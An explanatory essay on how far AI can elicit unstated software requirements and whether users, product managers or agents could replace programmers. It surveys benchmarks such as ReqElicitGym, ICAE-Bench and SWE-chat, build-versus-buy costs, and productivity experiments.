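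Nobody can look up the answers to the last five questions, because the clinic has never needed a rule. When a father rang to cancel an appointment that the mother had made, the receptionist used her judgement, and another receptionist might have done something else. With software, the clinic has to choose a policy in advance. The doctors may want a fee for late cancellations while the manager worries about losing patients. The law may settle some points, such as the age at which a child can make medical decisions, but not all of them. If no one raises the matter, the programmer or the agent decides by default, since the program has to do something when the father clicks "cancel".

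Another clinic might already have decided this in a written policy on fees, which the programmer could read. The programmer needs to know whether an answer exists and where to find it, but the wording of the request gives few clues.

The easiest questions to miss are those that arise only in certain circumstances. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI models satisfied requirements that their instructions left out when giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. In 41% of cases the models met an unstated requirement almost every time. The figure was 71% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 23% for conditional ones, such as warning travellers about the weather. The newest model tested for these figures was OpenAI's o3-mini, which is long out of date, and today's models probably guess better.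 But it makes sense that people, too, would miss conditional requirements more often than format ones. Most of the clinic's undecided questions are conditional, arising only when a cancellation is late, the patient is a child, or the same person has cancelled five times.

### Which limits apply to any interpreter?

The argument that programmers are safe depends on these difficulties applying to machines as well as people, and some of them don't. Precision, for instance, is laborious mainly because people get tired and bored. An AI can list hundreds of cases and draft a rule for each. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) surveys early research in which AI helps turn an informal request into specifications that a computer can check. A person still has to make the choices that matter to them, but that is far less work than writing everything out.

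Tacit knowledge is harder to classify. Breaux and Singhal expect language models to do badly with it, because training data is unlikely to include needs that nobody has spoken or written down. Shaw gives a similar reason for doubting that AI can judge whether software suits its purpose. This is a good argument about what a model knows when a project begins, but a weaker one about what it can find out. A human analyst also arrives knowing nothing of the clinic's habits and learns them by asking questions and watching. A model that can question the receptionists and read the appointment records could do some of the same, though it can't notice a strange smell in a chemical plant without a sensor.

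In one experiment, a model's guide to how experts think helped novices more than a guide based on interviews with experts. For *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 320 conversations between maths tutors and children, including experts' replies to the children's mistakes, and had it write a guide to the experts' thinking. Earlier researchers had produced a similar guide by interviewing four expert tutors. Novices then used one of the two guides to reply to children's mistakes, and those with the model's guide came closer to the experts' standard by about half a point on a ten-point scale. A guide the model wrote without seeing the conversations did no better than the interview-based one, so the improvement came from the experts' behaviour. The replies improved mainly in how caring they were, with no clear difference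 in how useful they were, and GPT-4o also did the scoring. The experiment is modest evidence, but it suggests that some knowledge counts as tacit only because people are bad at describing what they do.

Interview transcripts can also imply requirements that the speakers never stated. In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026), experts judged that 75% of the unstated requirements a model inferred could usefully automate work or save time. Taste may be harder to uncover, since the models tested in *ReqElicitGym* (2026) hardly ever elicited preferences about visual style.

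Some information is unavailable to anyone interpreting a request. In the study of requests for help, both the expert and the novice failed on about 15% of the requests they had in common. Some of those tasks may have been difficult, but if a request leaves out something essential and the listener has no way to ask or observe, more intelligence won't supply it. An interpreter also can't know for certain what next year's regulations will require.

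Disagreements and unformed wants are a different kind of limit, because there is no answer yet for an interpreter to discover. AI could help by pointing out the conflict, predicting what each side would accept, or building three versions in an afternoon for people to try. It could even choose a policy itself, if the clinic let it. But if the clinic wants to set its own policy, someone there has to decide how to treat late cancellations and divorced parents. That decision belongs to the manager and the doctors, whether or not the clinic employs programmers.

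## How well AI finds out what users want

A good interviewer could learn from the clinic's receptionists where they keep the waiting list and which appointments come with an interpreter. The argument that programmers are safe depends on AI being unable to do this. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether it can by having language models interview people, or other models simulating people, about the software they want.

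### Interviews with students

Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025), in *LLMREI*, had GPT-4o conduct 33 interviews by text chat. The interviewees, mostly computer science students, read a description of a business and then played someone who worked there. The business was either a hair and nail salon that wanted to manage its appointments and staff schedules, or a ski resort with three locations that wanted a booking system. The researchers listed 8 requirements for the salon and 12 for the resort, and checked how many came up in the interviews.

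GPT-4o fully elicited 61% of the requirements and partly elicited another 13% when given a three-sentence prompt that told it to "bombard the stakeholder with questions" but to ask them one at a time. It elicited fewer with a much longer prompt that included detailed interview guidelines. About 60% of its questions under the short prompt depended on the particular business or on what the interviewee had just said, and the rest could have come from a standard list. When one interviewee was unsure how customers should make a booking and asked for help, the model wrote out the whole process. That helps a client who has no opinion, but the requirement then comes from the model rather than the client.

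The researchers compared GPT-4o with people only on mistakes, such as asking vague questions or failing to summarise. It made about as many as student interviewers who had received some training; no professional analysts took part. The researchers don't report how many requirements the students elicited, so it is unknown whether a person would do better or worse than 61%.

### Interviews with simulated clients

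*ReqElicitGym*, published in February 2026, replaces the students with a language model so that it can test many AI systems with the same clients. Three doctoral students turned detailed descriptions of 101 websites, ranging from online shops to job boards, into full lists of requirements. For each website, they then wrote a short opening request that kept the main functions and left out the details. For example, a client might ask for a website that searches for stocks and generates reports, without saying how the search should work or what the reports should contain. The 632 missing details, about six per website, are the implicit requirements. They concern interaction (what visitors can do), content (what information the site shows) or visual style.

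The model under test sees only the opening request. It asks one question per turn, for up to 20 turns, and decides when to stop. The simulated client knows the implicit requirements but reveals one only when a question touches on it. If a question touches on none of them, the client replies that it doesn't care. Another model acts as judge and keeps track of which requirements the questions have uncovered. At the end of each interview, the researchers calculate

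elicitation rate = implicit requirements uncovered / all implicit requirements for that website

and average the result over the 101 websites.

The best of the seven models, DeepSeek V3.2, scored 0.32, meaning it found about a third of the requirements. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.08. DeepSeek found nearly half of the requirements about interaction and content, but no model found more than about 1% of those about visual style. Average scores by type of website ranged from 0.05 for online shops to 0.27 for dashboards, which display data in charts and tables.

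Some models stopped too early. Claude Opus 4.5 ended its interviews after about six turns, so it would have needed a useful answer almost every time to find all the requirements. GPT-5.2 used nearly all of its 20 turns but still missed most of the requirements.

A second score measures how early a model asks useful questions. A question that uncovers a requirement at turn *i* earns 1/log₂(*i* + 1) points, or 1 point at the first turn and half a point at the third. The final score is the total divided by what an interviewer would earn if every question uncovered a requirement until none remained. When the researchers let the models reason before each question, all seven improved on this score. But several also ended their interviews much sooner, and DeepSeek's elicitation rate fell from 0.32 to 0.19.

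To check whether the simulated client was realistic, the researchers asked it the questions from 33 interviews with people and compared what it revealed with what the people had revealed. Agreement was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's decisions about which questions were relevant matched those of human experts equally well. But the 33 interviews appear to be the ones from the GPT-4o study, which involved the same two businesses and the same number of interviews for each. If so, the comparison shows that the simulated client behaves much like a student playing a role, which is weaker evidence that it behaves like someone whose business depends on the software.

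The scoring also gives no credit for a sensible question that isn't on the list. An analyst who asked whether the stock website had to meet any financial regulations would hear that the client didn't care. No human analyst took the test, so it's unclear whether a score of 0.32 is well below what a person would achieve or close to it.

### How much depends on the instructions

The low scores depended heavily on the instructions the models were given. In May 2026, Jin, Jin and colleagues used the same 101 websites in *From Chat to Interview* to compare ways of instructing a model, including both prompts from the GPT-4o study. They also tested their own system, OntoAgent, which uses a structured store of interview topics.

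| Instructions | All requirements | Interaction | Content | Visual style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic interviewer prompt | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.13 | under 0.01 |
| Long interview guidelines | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Three-sentence prompt | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Prompt based on common interviewer mistakes | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| OntoAgent | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The first row's figures are identical to the earlier ones for GPT-5.2, so they may come from a slightly different model than the GPT-5.1 used for OntoAgent. Even so, a better prompt alone seems to have raised the elicitation rate from 0.13 to 0.52.

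OntoAgent's store is a tree with three main branches: interaction, content and style. Each branch has topics such as login or search, and each topic has details to settle, such as how to sort the search results, with a suggested question for each detail. Experts chose the main branches, and a language model filled in the rest from descriptions of other websites. Before an interview, OntoAgent ranks the topics by how relevant they seem to the client's request. After every answer, it ranks the remaining questions again and drops topics the client has rejected. Adding the tree to the basic model raised the rate to 0.41, and ranking the topics at the start raised it to 0.58, while the later steps added less.

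OntoAgent did almost no better than the best prompt on interaction and content. Nearly all of its advantage came from visual style, which has its own branch in the tree. The models had apparently been missing style requirements because they didn't ask about them, and reminding them to ask was enough to fix much of the problem.

The test favours OntoAgent because the three branches of its tree are the categories the researchers used to classify the implicit requirements, and the descriptions it learned from belong to the same collection as the test websites. The two sets of websites don't overlap, but the tree might be less useful for other kinds of software, such as payroll or hospital systems. In a trial, six students played clients of the salon and the ski resort and rated OntoAgent's effectiveness at 5.9 out of 7, against 5.1 for the best prompt.

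The researchers also ran OntoAgent with the six other models from the original test. Claude Opus 4.5, which had come last with 0.08, now scored 0.63. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from first place to last, with 0.55. The original ranking therefore reflected how the models behave without guidance more than how well they can interview.

This weakens the claim that AI can't do elicitation. If a model fails because nobody told it what to ask about, one person can write better instructions and thousands of projects can use them. Human analysts also rely on experience of what clients tend to forget. But such instructions mostly cover questions that come up often. They would include a question about the clinic's confirmation messages, but would be much less likely to include one about which appointments the nurses want to discuss by phone before a patient cancels. The interviewer would have to discover that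 by following up on something a nurse said.

### Which questions help

Clients have limited patience, so an interviewer also has to choose its questions well. To study this, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) took bug reports from real open-source software and had GPT-5 rewrite them without some of the information, such as an error message or the program's expected behavior. A coding agent then tried to fix each bug, either immediately or after another model had questioned a simulated user who could see the original report.

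| What the coding agent received | Faults fixed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete report | 22.4% | none |
| Incomplete report and answers to GPT-5's questions | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Incomplete report and answers to a specially trained model's questions | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Original report | 41.6% | none |

GPT-5's questions closed about two thirds of the gap between the incomplete and original reports. The specially trained model, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card, closed three quarters of it with fewer questions.

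Information about the error, such as the message displayed in a crash, seemed to help the most, though the estimates were too uncertain to rank the types of information firmly. It also mattered whether the user could answer. People can usually copy an error message or look up their program's version, but they rarely know what was happening inside the program. In one case, the fault was unwanted spaces in a PDF. The trained model asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, while GPT-5 asked the user, among other things, to examine an intermediate file and work out what kind of spaces it contained.

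Beyond a certain number of questions, the success rate stopped rising, and a smaller share of the questions had answers in the original report. Bad questions can also do harm by filling the agent's instructions with useless material. When the researchers trained the model without rewarding answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. Even with the full training, only about 37% of the model's questions had answers in the original report, no better than GPT-5's share.

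Agents do much better on small tasks. For *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) took short programming problems and removed the goal or a necessary condition, or replaced an exact term with a vague one. The best of the eleven systems they tested, GPT5-Coder, recovered 95% of the missing conditions through dialogue, while the two weakest recovered less than 40%. GPT5-Coder tended to put several questions in one message, which *ReqElicitGym* doesn't allow. Qwen2.5-Coder often asked one question, waited for the answer and only then identified another it needed to ask.

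The size of the task probably explains much of the difference between 95% and 32%. A missing sort order is easy to notice because a program that sorts a list has to put the items in some order. But a website will work in any colour, so a model has no obvious reason to ask which one the user wants.

Agents in *ClarEval* had the most trouble with vague words. They were better at noticing missing information than at noticing that a familiar phrase, such as "clean up", could mean several things. People make the same mistake. The programmers of Shaw's chemical reactor, for example, misunderstood "controlled variables".

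### From answers to working software

*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested how well coding agents find out what a client wants and then build it. The researchers collected 480 open-source projects and had AI write a detailed requirements document for each from its code and tests. AI then condensed each document into a vague request of a couple of hundred words, in the voice of a manager with no technical background. A coding agent received the request, could ask a simulated user up to 16 questions, and then had to build the program from scratch. The researchers checked the program's behaviour with tests the agent hadn't seen.

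Claude Opus 4.8 did best, passing 38.2% of the tests, and GPT-5.5 passed 37.2%. No model passed every test on more than 13 of the 480 projects.

The researchers varied how vague the request was on a subset of 50 smaller projects. The vaguest version left out slightly more than 20 points per project on average, the middle version restored some of them, and the mildest kept most of the full document. Four of the six models passed the most tests when they had the full document, and asking questions about a vague request recovered only part of the difference. Even when the researchers added all the simulated user's answers to the vague request, those four did worse than with the full document. The agents had the information, but it was scattered, and they didn't always put it together correctly.

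Other experiments on the smaller projects point the same way.

- **More questions.** The model GLM-5.1 passed 22.9% of the tests when it could ask 8 questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24. The share of omitted details it uncovered kept rising, from 58% with 8 questions to 71% with 24.
- **Different tools.** GPT-5.5 uncovered slightly more of the details when it worked in a program called OpenHands than in Claude Code, but the share of tests it passed fell from 53.3% to 31.5%.
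- **Ready-made examples.** GLM-5.1's pass rate rose from 37.4% to 61.8% when the researchers gave it files of sample inputs and correct outputs that it could run. It could have obtained the same examples by asking, but then it would have had to turn them into tests itself.

In these experiments, agents often found out what the program should do but failed to make it do that. Programmers who argue that finding out what users want is the hard part would expect the opposite. The result may not last, because agents' ability to build software has been improving very quickly. As they make fewer mistakes in building, misunderstood requirements will account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

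The test also differs from a conversation with an ordinary client. Many of the omitted details are technical, such as the exact format of an error message. An ordinary client, such as a clinic manager, couldn't answer many of the agent's questions and wouldn't care about the answers. The researchers also told the simulated user to behave like a strict technical lead who never volunteers information.

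Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, analysed an agent's attempts at 45,769 tasks, most of which involved fixing faults. The agent's success depended mainly on the size of the project and how scattered the necessary changes were. The wording of the request, measured by features such as sentence structure and unclear pronouns, mattered mostly for tasks of medium difficulty. But a clearly worded request can still leave out something essential, so this result is weak evidence of how well agents find out what users want.

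### Clients who already know the answers

In all of these tests, somebody had written down the answers before the questions began. The simulated users could consult a list or an original report, and the students had just read a description of their business. The tests therefore resemble only the easier part of the clinic's problem, such as asking a receptionist who knows where the waiting list is. They don't include a manager who is wrong about how the receptionists work, or two doctors who disagree about charging for late cancellations. They also don't show whether an AI would notice that it was talking to the wrong person.

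A simulated client may also be easier to interview than a person. In *A Retrieval-Augmented Automated Stakeholder for Requirements Elicitation Education* (Binkhonain and Alharbi, 2026), 69 students practised interviewing either simulated clients or university staff playing clients. The students found the staff more realistic and engaging, but those who interviewed the simulated clients asked better questions and identified the software's features more completely. A busy real client might be harder still to interview than staff playing a role. But many real clients are happy to talk at length about their work, whereas the simulated client in *ReqElicitGym* never volunteers anything, so it isn't obvious whether the scores are too high or too low.

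The scores are certainly out of date. The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and most of the interviewing results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. More recent models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, might do considerably better, or they might still tend not to ask about things they can guess.

There is strong evidence that AI can find out many unstated requirements when the person it asks knows the answer, and simple instructions improve its results a great deal. It is still unknown whether AI does this as well as a good analyst. To find out, researchers would need to have both gather requirements from real clients for the same project, then see which version of the software the clients preferred after a few months of use.

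### Finding requirements without asking

AI can learn what software should do from interviews and also from what people have said and written for other purposes, and it can read far more of this material than an analyst could.

*LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* tested how well Claude Sonnet 4.5 could find requirements in interviews at eSentire, a cybersecurity company. The model was given transcripts of twelve interviews, each about an hour long, that eSentire staff had held with colleagues. With the best of four settings, it found every requirement that the speakers had stated, but 27% of the items it listed weren't stated requirements. That share was 59% with the worst setting. The model's most common mistake was to treat any mention of manual work as a request to automate it.

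That mistake is close to a useful skill, because some manual work is worth automating even if nobody has asked for it. In one interview, staff said they assessed analysts partly by listening to recordings of their calls, for two hours per analyst each month. The model, which also had a list of the company's software, suggested using one of those tools to transcribe and check the calls automatically. The two experts judged most of the model's unstated requirements useful and many of them new, but they agreed only moderately about which ones were useful. They often complained that the suggestions lacked technical detail or relied on functions that the company's tools didn't have.

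People conducted these interviews, so the study tests AI's ability to interpret them but not to conduct them. The study still matters for jobs because, if AI can turn an hour of conversation into a list of requirements, the person who holds the conversation needs to be good at talking to staff but may not need to know how to program.

*Agent4RE* (2026) describes a system that can produce a specification after a short exchange with a human user. One AI agent interviews another, which plays the client and answers from a summary of the project and its own general knowledge. For a clinic's software, this could quickly list what most clinics need. It can't reveal anything specific to one clinic, and someone could easily mistake the invented answers for facts about that clinic.

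Existing software is another source of requirements. The requirements documents in *ICAE-Bench* show that AI can work backwards from a program to a detailed description of what it does. The researchers checked each document by having Claude Opus 4.8 rebuild the program from it, and corrected the document or the tests where either was wrong. A company that wants to replace an old system could use the same method to avoid a lot of interviewing. But the description would include old mistakes and rules that no longer serve a purpose, and, as Brooks warned, nobody wants an exact copy of the old system.

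Records of how people use a program can show which parts of it matter. Suppose the clinic's logs show that a receptionist copies the waiting list into a spreadsheet every morning. The program may lack something she needs, or she may just like spreadsheets. The logs can't show which, but an AI system that noticed the pattern could ask her the next time she did it.

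## Whether users or other staff could do the specifying

At many companies, programmers already share the work of finding out what users want with product managers, business analysts and experts in the users' field. If agents can write the code, a company might let those people, or the users themselves, tell the agents what to build. Someone would still have to specify the software, but it wouldn't have to be a programmer.

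### Who does it now

For *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (2021), Palomares, Franch and colleagues interviewed 24 experienced practitioners at 12 Swedish companies about one project each. Customers took part directly in the elicitation in 15 cases, and end users in only two. Within the companies, people in technical roles, such as developers and software architects, took part most often. Seven interviewees mentioned an analyst, the most common single role, and four mentioned a marketing unit.

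The technical staff often joined to estimate what a requirement would cost, judge whether it was feasible or suggest how to implement it. Some had no contact with customers. At one company, customers spoke to the marketing unit, which entered their requests in a tracking tool for a system manager to turn into a specification. One interviewee didn't know how the company had elicited the requirements, because another department had done it. Smaller firms divide the work less sharply. In *Requirements engineering current practice and capability* (2014), a survey of small and medium-sized software companies in New Zealand, 24 of 30 companies had employees for whom requirements were a minor part of the job.

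Both studies are older than coding agents, which may reduce the value of what programmers contributed. A customer usually can't tell which of two similar requests will take a day and which will take a month, so it helps to have a programmer involved in the discussion. The programmer's estimate matters less if an agent can build both within hours.

Product managers have also started to make prototypes and write code themselves. Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, surveyed 885 product managers at Microsoft between April and June 2025. Among those who didn't manage other people, 73% used AI to draft or refine documents, but only 12% used it to make prototypes or write code. One turned a research paper into a working prototype in under two hours, and estimated that this would previously have taken them or an engineer one to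 two days. Many were reluctant to let AI write specifications, because they would have to answer for any mistakes. About half of those who shared their background had studied computer science, so the product managers surveyed are not typical of the staff who might replace programmers.

### Merging the roles

Some companies are now combining these jobs. LinkedIn has replaced its programme for new product managers with one that teaches coding, design and product management together, according to *Why LinkedIn is turning PMs into AI-powered "full stack builders"* in Lenny's Newsletter. It has also created a "full stack builder" career path open to staff from any department. Gothelf (2026), in *How to manage the inevitable mess of running a company*, describes two firms, with about 100 and 4,000 employees, that are merging designers and product managers into a single role responsible for taking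 an idea from conception to production. Neither firm had worked out exactly how people would do this. Gothelf also quotes Andrew Ambrosino of OpenAI, who called getting rid of the product role "a terrible idea" because being able to use Excel doesn't qualify anyone to work in finance.

Laurie Voss, a co-founder of the software company npm, expects programmers to take over the product work. In *We are all Product Engineers now* (2026), Voss assumes that agents will eventually write, review, test and deploy the code, leaving people to work out what users want. Bronsdon (2026), in *Software Engineering is Dead. Long Live Product Engineering*, presents this as the return of the systems analyst. In the 1960s, systems analysts studied how an organisation worked and decided what a program should do, and programmers then wrote it.

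These accounts don't show who will get the merged jobs. A company could keep its programmers and teach them to interview customers, or keep its product managers and give them agents. Either way, it might need fewer people. We can't tell from job titles who will be kept, because what a product manager does varies widely between companies, as Cagan (2026) notes in *AI and the Future of the Product Role*.

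### Correcting instead of specifying

Agents make the prototypes that Brooks recommended so easy to build that users may be able to skip much of the specification. A user can describe roughly what she wants, look at the result, say what is wrong with it and try again.

Trying a rough version works well when people discover what they want only by seeing something. In one of the Swedish projects, a company was moving an old system to a new platform. Nobody knew how the old system worked, and the customer realised what needed to change only when tests of the new system produced unwanted results. Finding this out would have cost much less if the customer had tried a rough version in the first week. Rough versions also help with visual style, which AI interviewers often fail to ask about, because users who would never think to mention a colour can easily say they dislike the one on the screen.

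But users can correct only what they notice, and they are unlikely to notice rare cases. Suppose a program mishandles one order in a thousand. Someone who tries it on 50 orders has about a 5% chance of seeing the fault, while a business that takes 200 orders a day will run into it about every five days. Security flaws are even harder to notice, because a program that leaks customers' addresses can look exactly like one that doesn't.

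Making new versions easy to produce doesn't resolve conflicts between users either. Whoever gives the instructions will correct the program until it suits them. A clinic's receptionist, for example, could end up with an excellent tool for the front desk that makes the nurses' work harder.

AI can help with the first two problems. An agent can generate thousands of unusual orders, ask the user about the doubtful ones, and have another agent look for security flaws. A user without technical training might not know to request any of this, so the benefit depends largely on whether the tools do it automatically.

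### Earlier attempts to do without programmers

People have hoped to remove programmers from the process since the early days of the profession. The designers of COBOL, a business programming language from 1959, made it resemble English partly so that managers could read the programs. In 1974 IBM researchers introduced the database query language that became SQL, intending it for people who were not computer specialists. In *Application Development Without Programmers* (1981), the consultant James Martin argued that demand for new software was outrunning the supply of programmers, and that users should build more of their own with simpler tools.

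COBOL and SQL became very successful, but mostly among programmers and other specialists. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the real barrier for users was a lack of the skilled judgment to make good decisions and remain accountable for them, not the difficulty of learning the syntax.

Their examples leave out the spreadsheet, where users did take over much of the work. After VisiCalc appeared in 1979, accountants and managers could build budgets and forecasts without asking a programmer. They knew the subject, they could work by trial and correction because the totals updated as soon as they changed a number, and they were often the only people who used the result. Many of these jobs were too small for anyone to have hired a programmer.

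Spreadsheets also show how such tools can fail as the work they handle grows. In autumn 2020, Public Health England left nearly 16,000 positive COVID-19 tests out of its daily figures because an old spreadsheet format had run out of rows. O'Reilly describes a similar pattern with websites. Tools such as WordPress let people create a site without coding, but successful sites grew more complex and needed specialists.

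This history suggests that users take over small tools more readily than large systems. It is weaker evidence about how large a system users can manage with today's agents. COBOL made instructions easier to write, but people still had to work out each one, whereas an agent can fill in missing details, test the program and repair it.

### Build or buy

Users who want software without hiring a programmer can often buy it. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, set out the costs an organisation would have to compare before building its own. Over a chosen number of months,

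cost of buying = Σ*p* + *I* + *A* + *S*

cost of building = *B* + *V* + *M* + Σ(*h* + *m*) + *λF*

Here Σ means the total over all the months. For a buyer, *p* is the monthly price, *I* the cost of connecting the product to other systems, *A* administration and *S* the cost of being locked in to the supplier. For a builder, *B* is the cost of writing the software, *V* of checking it and *M* of moving over from the old system. Hosting costs *h* a month and maintenance *m*, and *λF* is the expected cost of failures. Building makes sense when

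cost of building + Δ < cost of buying

where Δ covers things that are hard to price, such as trust and convenience. It can be negative if the organisation values having control over its own tool.

The table applies this to two cases over three years, using invented numbers. The first is a screen recorder for 20 employees, at $15 each per month. The second is a payroll system for a company with 500 employees, at $10 each per month.

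| Cost over three years | Screen recorder | Payroll system |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription (Σ*p*) | $10,800 | $180,000 |
| Integration, administration and lock-in (*I* + *A* + *S*) | $1,700 | $90,000 |
| **Total for buying** | **$12,500** | **$270,000** |
| Writing (*B*) | $1,500 | $30,000 |
| Checking (*V*) | $1,000 | $150,000 |
| Moving over (*M*) | $500 | $50,000 |
| Hosting (Σ*h*) | $700 | $20,000 |
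| Maintenance (Σ*m*) | $3,600 | $220,000 |
| Expected cost of failures (*λF*) | $500 | $100,000 |
| Hard-to-price factors (Δ) | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| **Total for building** | **$8,800** | **$590,000** |

The company should build the screen recorder, but only because the agent can write the code. If it had to pay a programmer $20,000 to write it by hand, building would cost $27,300 and buying would be better.

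The company should buy the payroll system even if an agent could write the code for free, because building would still cost $560,000, more than twice as much as buying. Payroll rules change often, mistakes can break the law, and a supplier can spread the work of keeping up with the rules over many customers. Agents may well also reduce the combined cost of checking, maintenance and failures, but even with free code, that cost would have to fall by more than 60% before building became cheaper.

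### Are customers building instead of buying?

Organisations can build more than they used to. On Vibe Code Bench, which tests whether AI can create a web application from a short specification, Malo and colleagues report scores of 86% to 92% for nine recent models. These scores are averages across tests of the applications' functions, not the share of applications that worked completely. They also describe the Craft suite, an open-source attempt to recreate 12 well-known programs, including Photoshop and Excel. Its public repositories grew to 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days, with AI credited on at least 61% of the changes. The project rated its programs' readiness for real work at a median of 50%.

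*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people. McKinsey asked those whose organisations regularly used AI whether they had decided against buying any software product or feature because coding agents let them make their own version. 32% said their organisation had done so at least once, ranging from 17% in the public and social sector to 41% in technology. Since a single small feature was enough for a yes, the result doesn't show how much revenue suppliers lost. It also doesn't show whether the home-made tools worked.

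Other figures compiled by Malo and colleagues show less change. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 77% of the developers who built software for their own organisations made small scripts, and 63% made internal tools for their teams. Only 19% said they were replacing a paid supplier. Between 2022 and 2025, ready-made software rose from 46.3% to 49.6% of US private investment in software, while software that firms built for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. However, the national statistics value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so they would not capture the extra output of a team that built twice as much for the same wages, or a tool that an accountant built over a weekend.

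A company that builds software instead of buying it may still use programmers. Technology firms, which reported the most forgone purchases, employ plenty of them. The McKinsey figure is good evidence that some customers are doing without a supplier, but weak evidence of how many are doing without programmers. The supplier's programmers could lose work whether or not the customer uses programmers of its own.

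### Vibe coding and supervised agents

Narayanan and Kapoor use "vibe coding" to mean telling an agent what to build without supervising it or reading the code. The user notices only what is visibly broken, and may not have the skills to check anything else. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with "agentic engineering", in which a person directs the agent, stays in control and is responsible for the result. Many projects fall between the two.

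*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected records of almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers used coding agents. It defines vibe coding differently, as a session in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer saved to the project. An engineer who reviewed every line but typed none would therefore count as a vibe coder. Vibe coding accounted for 41% of sessions, and its share rose from under 20% in February 2026 to more than half in recent months.

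| | Human wrote all the code | Human and agent both wrote code | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | 25% | 34% | 41% |
| Security flaws introduced per 1,000 lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Median AI cost per 100 saved lines | $1.33 | $0.92 | $2.71 |

At these rates, a program of 10,000 lines would gain about five security flaws from vibe coding and about one from a human. The researchers counted flaws with an automatic scanner, which misses some real problems and flags some harmless code. People may also choose vibe coding for different kinds of projects, so the agent may not cause the whole difference.

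The gap may also be changing. Narayanan and Kapoor quoted the first release of the data, from April 2026, in which vibe coding produced security flaws at nine times the human rate. In the September release, the ratio was 3.8, and the share of agents' code that developers kept had risen from 44% to 59%. Agents may have improved, but the dataset had also grown from 205 projects to 707, so the two releases don't cover the same set of developers.

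Most of these vibe coders were paying attention. In sessions with Claude Code, developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, and did so about as often when the agent wrote all the code. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. So developers already get what they want largely by correcting drafts. But the dataset covers only developers who chose to publish their sessions. A shop owner might correct the agent just as often about page layout but never ask how the site stores passwords.

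### The bet against users

Narayanan and Kapoor bet that users won't replace software engineers. They accept that people in every field will make more one-off tools for themselves, but they don't think companies can hire unqualified vibe coders to produce software that customers depend on. They cite the technology executive Aaron Levie, who says chief executives overestimate AI because they can make a quick prototype but don't see the other 90% of the work. Addy Osmani of Google, whom O'Reilly quotes, similarly observed that non-programmers using early tools could produce an impressive demo but got stuck on the last 30% of a complex program because they couldn't debug it.

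The best evidence against the bet comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read the transcripts, inferred each user's occupation where it could and judged whether the session succeeded. A "verified success" also required firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved work or the user's explicit confirmation. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations had verified successes 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. On a looser measure that included partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. Managers did slightly better than software engineers on the strict measure, perhaps because they more often tell the agent when they are satisfied.

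Knowledge of the task made a bigger difference. Sessions reached verified success 15% of the time when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and 28% to 33% of the time when the user was rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, similar estimated value and the same broad type of user. Its example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python, a programming language, but knows exactly which rules a Python script must apply and spots the case it gets wrong at the end of the month. That accountant can state the requirements and check the result without a programmer.

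Automatic checks don't replace this kind of knowledge. Malo and colleagues cite a physicist who supervised an agent as it wrote scientific software and noticed that one calculation was physically invalid, even though it had passed its numerical tests. A programmer without training in physics could easily have missed it.

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, judged success from transcripts and didn't know whether anyone used the software afterwards. People also chose their own tasks, and a lawyer's script for finding missing clauses in contracts is probably easier to get right than an engineer's changes to a payment system. So the near-equal success rates don't show that the lawyer could do the engineer's job, but they do suggest that many people can now get a useful program from an agent without a programmer to interpret what they want. The models have also improved since April.

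The bet looks safer for the payroll system than for the screen recorder. But even complex systems may not need programmers to specify them. An insurer could let 20 claims specialists design and correct their own tools, and employ a few engineers to check security, connect the tools to the company's records and keep them running. It would need those engineers for their technical skill and their willingness to answer for the result, not to work out what the software should do.

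## How much faster AI makes a given programming task

The number of engineers a company needs depends partly on how long each task takes them, however it divides up the work of specifying software. Since 2022, researchers have measured AI's effect on that time mostly by comparing programmers who could use it with programmers who couldn't. In one experiment AI cut the time by more than half, and in another it added about a fifth.

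### Experiments with autocomplete

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run in May and June 2022 with 95 freelance programmers, 45 of whom were randomly given GitHub Copilot. All were hired to write a simple web server, a program that receives a request for a file and sends back either the file or an error code. They were paid between $20 and $160, depending on speed. Among the 70 who finished, those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes the others took. The 95% confidence interval for that reduction, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from 21% to 89%.

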